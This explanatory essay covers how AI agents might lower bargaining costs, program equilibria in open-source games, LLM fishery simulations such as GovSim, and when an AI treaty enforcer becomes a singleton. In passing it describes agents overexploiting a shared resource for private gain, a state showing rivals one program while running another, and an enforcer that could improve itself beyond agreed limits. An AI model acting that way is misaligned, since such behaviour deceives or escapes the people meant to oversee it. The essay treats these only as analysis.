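Some conflicts might need neither a treaty nor a ruler if the people involved could bargain easily. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal if bargaining cost nothing. In practice, it is often too expensive to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the result. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks personal AI agents could make this far cheaper. His example in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* is a delivery truck whose route passes the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent asks for a fee to cover the diesel fumes, and the truck's agent pays it or chooses another street. If a neighbour in labour needs the quickest way to hospital, the agents let her through for free, and no central planner has to know about the child or the birth.

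Agents could also help large groups organize. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could quickly form a coalition and name a price. Today such a group might never form, because organizing it would be more trouble for each resident than it was worth.

A person whose consent is essential can still hold out for more money. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which every homeowner privately enters the lowest price they would accept from a developer. Software combines these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price. Krier thinks owners do best by answering honestly, because exaggerating may lose the deal and can't increase their payout.

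But that isn't always true. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 60, and the developer would pay up to 240 in total. If all three must agree and receive the same price, honest answers produce a price of 60 each. If the third owner claimed to need 75, the total would be 225, the deal would still go ahead, and that owner would gain 15. If the owner claimed more than 80, the deal would fail.

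The problem gets worse in large groups. In 1990 the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that if every member can veto a project and nobody outside contributes money, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even when the project is worthwhile. Faster bargaining doesn't solve this, because the obstacle is the information people keep private. Krier also suggests taxing owners on the value they claim for their property. This would discourage exaggeration but would require an authority that can collect the tax.

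Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts. They also expect congestion and prices that are harder to understand, and they leave the overall effect on welfare to future research. One reader of Krier's essay pointed out that some effort is useful. When applying for a job took effort, an application showed real interest, but AI now lets people send customized applications in bulk.

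Krier acknowledges that bargaining cannot decide who has which rights to begin with. A noisy bar has to pay residents if they have a right to quiet, but they have to pay the bar if it has a right to make noise. A poor farmer might also sell his right to clean air cheaply because he needs the cash, not because he cares less about clean air.

Krier also keeps a role for the state, which enforces contracts and bans acts too dangerous to price, such as releasing a deadly pathogen. The state can still break its own promises, although he hopes that open records and automated audits would discourage this. His proposal could greatly reduce the number of decisions governments have to make. But it offers much less help with arms races, because states have no court above them to enforce a bargain.

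### Programs that read each other's code

If AI agents acted for states, they might check each other's intentions directly. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines an open-source game as one in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. The programs form a "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004.

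Suppose each herder submits a program that limits the herd if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise grazes as many animals as possible. Both programs limit their herds, and each herder earns 10. A herder who submits anything else earns nothing at best. The promise to limit the herd is believable because the other side can read the program, and neither herder needs an authority to enforce it.

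This program is fragile, since one accidental extra space in the other program would end the cooperation. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes sturdier designs, including programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld published a simpler method that uses simulation.

In a version of this method, a program cooperates 5 per cent of the time without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, but the chain has a 5 per cent chance of stopping at every step. It stops after about 20 steps on average, always with cooperation, which every program in the chain then copies. If a program always overgrazed, the other would cooperate with it only 5 per cent of the time, and it would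 earn an average of 0.55, far less than the 10 it could get by cooperating.

Reading code has been less useful in practice. In a 2013 tournament, programmers submitted programs that played the prisoner's dilemma and could read each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* reports that analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. The organizers of a later tournament gave the programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

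Even in theory, players who can read each other's code aren't guaranteed a good outcome. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that every equilibrium of the ordinary game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs. If both herders submit programs that always overgraze, neither can gain by changing only their own. The players would still have to settle on the good equilibrium, though an announcement might be enough to get them there.

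A state might also show its rivals one program and use another. Even if it showed them the program it actually used, they might be unable to predict how that program would behave by reading it, since a modern AI model consists largely of billions of numbers. For both reasons, governments would need inspectors again.

### Sharing a lake

Experiments give some idea of how well AI agents cooperate without a ruler. Many use GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. As *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it, the agents play fishermen who decide at the same time how much to catch, then discuss the situation before the next round. A run lasts at most 12 simulated months and ends early if the fish die out.

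In the original fishery, the lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave in it doubles each month until the lake is full. Five agents can therefore catch 10 tonnes each a month indefinitely. If each takes 12 tonnes instead, they leave 40 tonnes in the first month, which grow to 80. In the second month they leave 20, which grow to 40, and in the third they empty the lake.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in the original study kept the resource going. Most of the others failed because they did not think through the long-term effects of what they took. The paper also describes a 2025 study in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences did better.

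Later evidence is mixed on whether more intelligent agents would solve the problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and in which capable models failed even when they had nothing to lose by coordinating. Better reasoning can help an agent see that overfishing will empty the lake, but also that the agent would gain by taking a little more while the others hold back.

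In a newer experiment, reported in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could propose rules and vote on them, and the simulation carried out the rules that passed. The researchers tried three levels of scarcity: plenty of fish, just enough to keep all five agents alive, and too few for the catch alone to support all five.

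When fish were plentiful, self-government added 22.5 percentage points to the share of runs in which all five members of the group survived. This advantage disappeared under fatal scarcity. When the catch cannot feed everyone, fishing rules can only determine who goes without, and a single ruler would face the same choice.

The improvement is evidence that agents can write useful rules for themselves, as the people in Ostrom's fisheries and pastures did. But the software enforced the agents' rules, and states have no such enforcer. The result is therefore better evidence for designing an enforcer jointly than for doing without one.

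These experiments are also a poor guide to how governments would behave. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites a comparison of AI models with people across 20 behavioural datasets, in which even the strongest models matched human behaviour only modestly.

### When is an enforcer a ruler?

A treaty with a strong enough enforcer might itself be a singleton under Bostrom's definition. The table compares some of the arrangements above on the two powers in his 2005 definition, supremacy and control.

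| Arrangement | Could it defeat every state together? | What does it control? | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inspector | No | Nothing; it only reports | No |
| Enforcer with limited force | No | One treaty | No |
| Dominant enforcer of a weapons ban | Yes | Weapons | Borderline |
| Dominant enforcer of agreements on every major issue | Yes | All major issues | Yes |
| Self-enforcing code that every state follows | It has no separate force | Whatever the code covers | Yes, if the code covers enough |

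The dominant enforcer of a weapons ban is a borderline singleton because it has far more power than its task requires. It does not set taxes or borders, but no state could stop it from doing so. It counts as a singleton only if "control" includes what it could do, not just what it does.

Scholars of world government similarly disagree about how much it should include. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), some mean a formal world state, while others argue for something much looser.

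Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly that a set of treaties that solved every major global problem would probably count as one. Solving those problems may well require a singleton in his sense, but that would not mean the world needed a single ruler. States bound by those treaties could still have different laws, accept each other's emigrants and learn from each other's mistakes in everything the treaties didn't cover.

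How safe an enforcer would be depends partly on whether the states could remove it. Suppose each of the ten states has one unit of military force and the enforcer has four. The enforcer could defeat any three states by itself. With the support of the states that kept to the treaty, it could defeat up to six that broke it. But eight states could remove it even if the other two defended it.

This enforcer would not be a singleton, because it could not prevent every threat to its supremacy. It could still punish a few cheats, which is enough to enforce the pollution treaty. A weapons treaty would be harder to enforce, because a state that secretly built a new weapon might soon have far more than one unit of force. The enforcer itself might grow beyond four units if it could improve itself, so the states would also need a way to measure and limit its strength.
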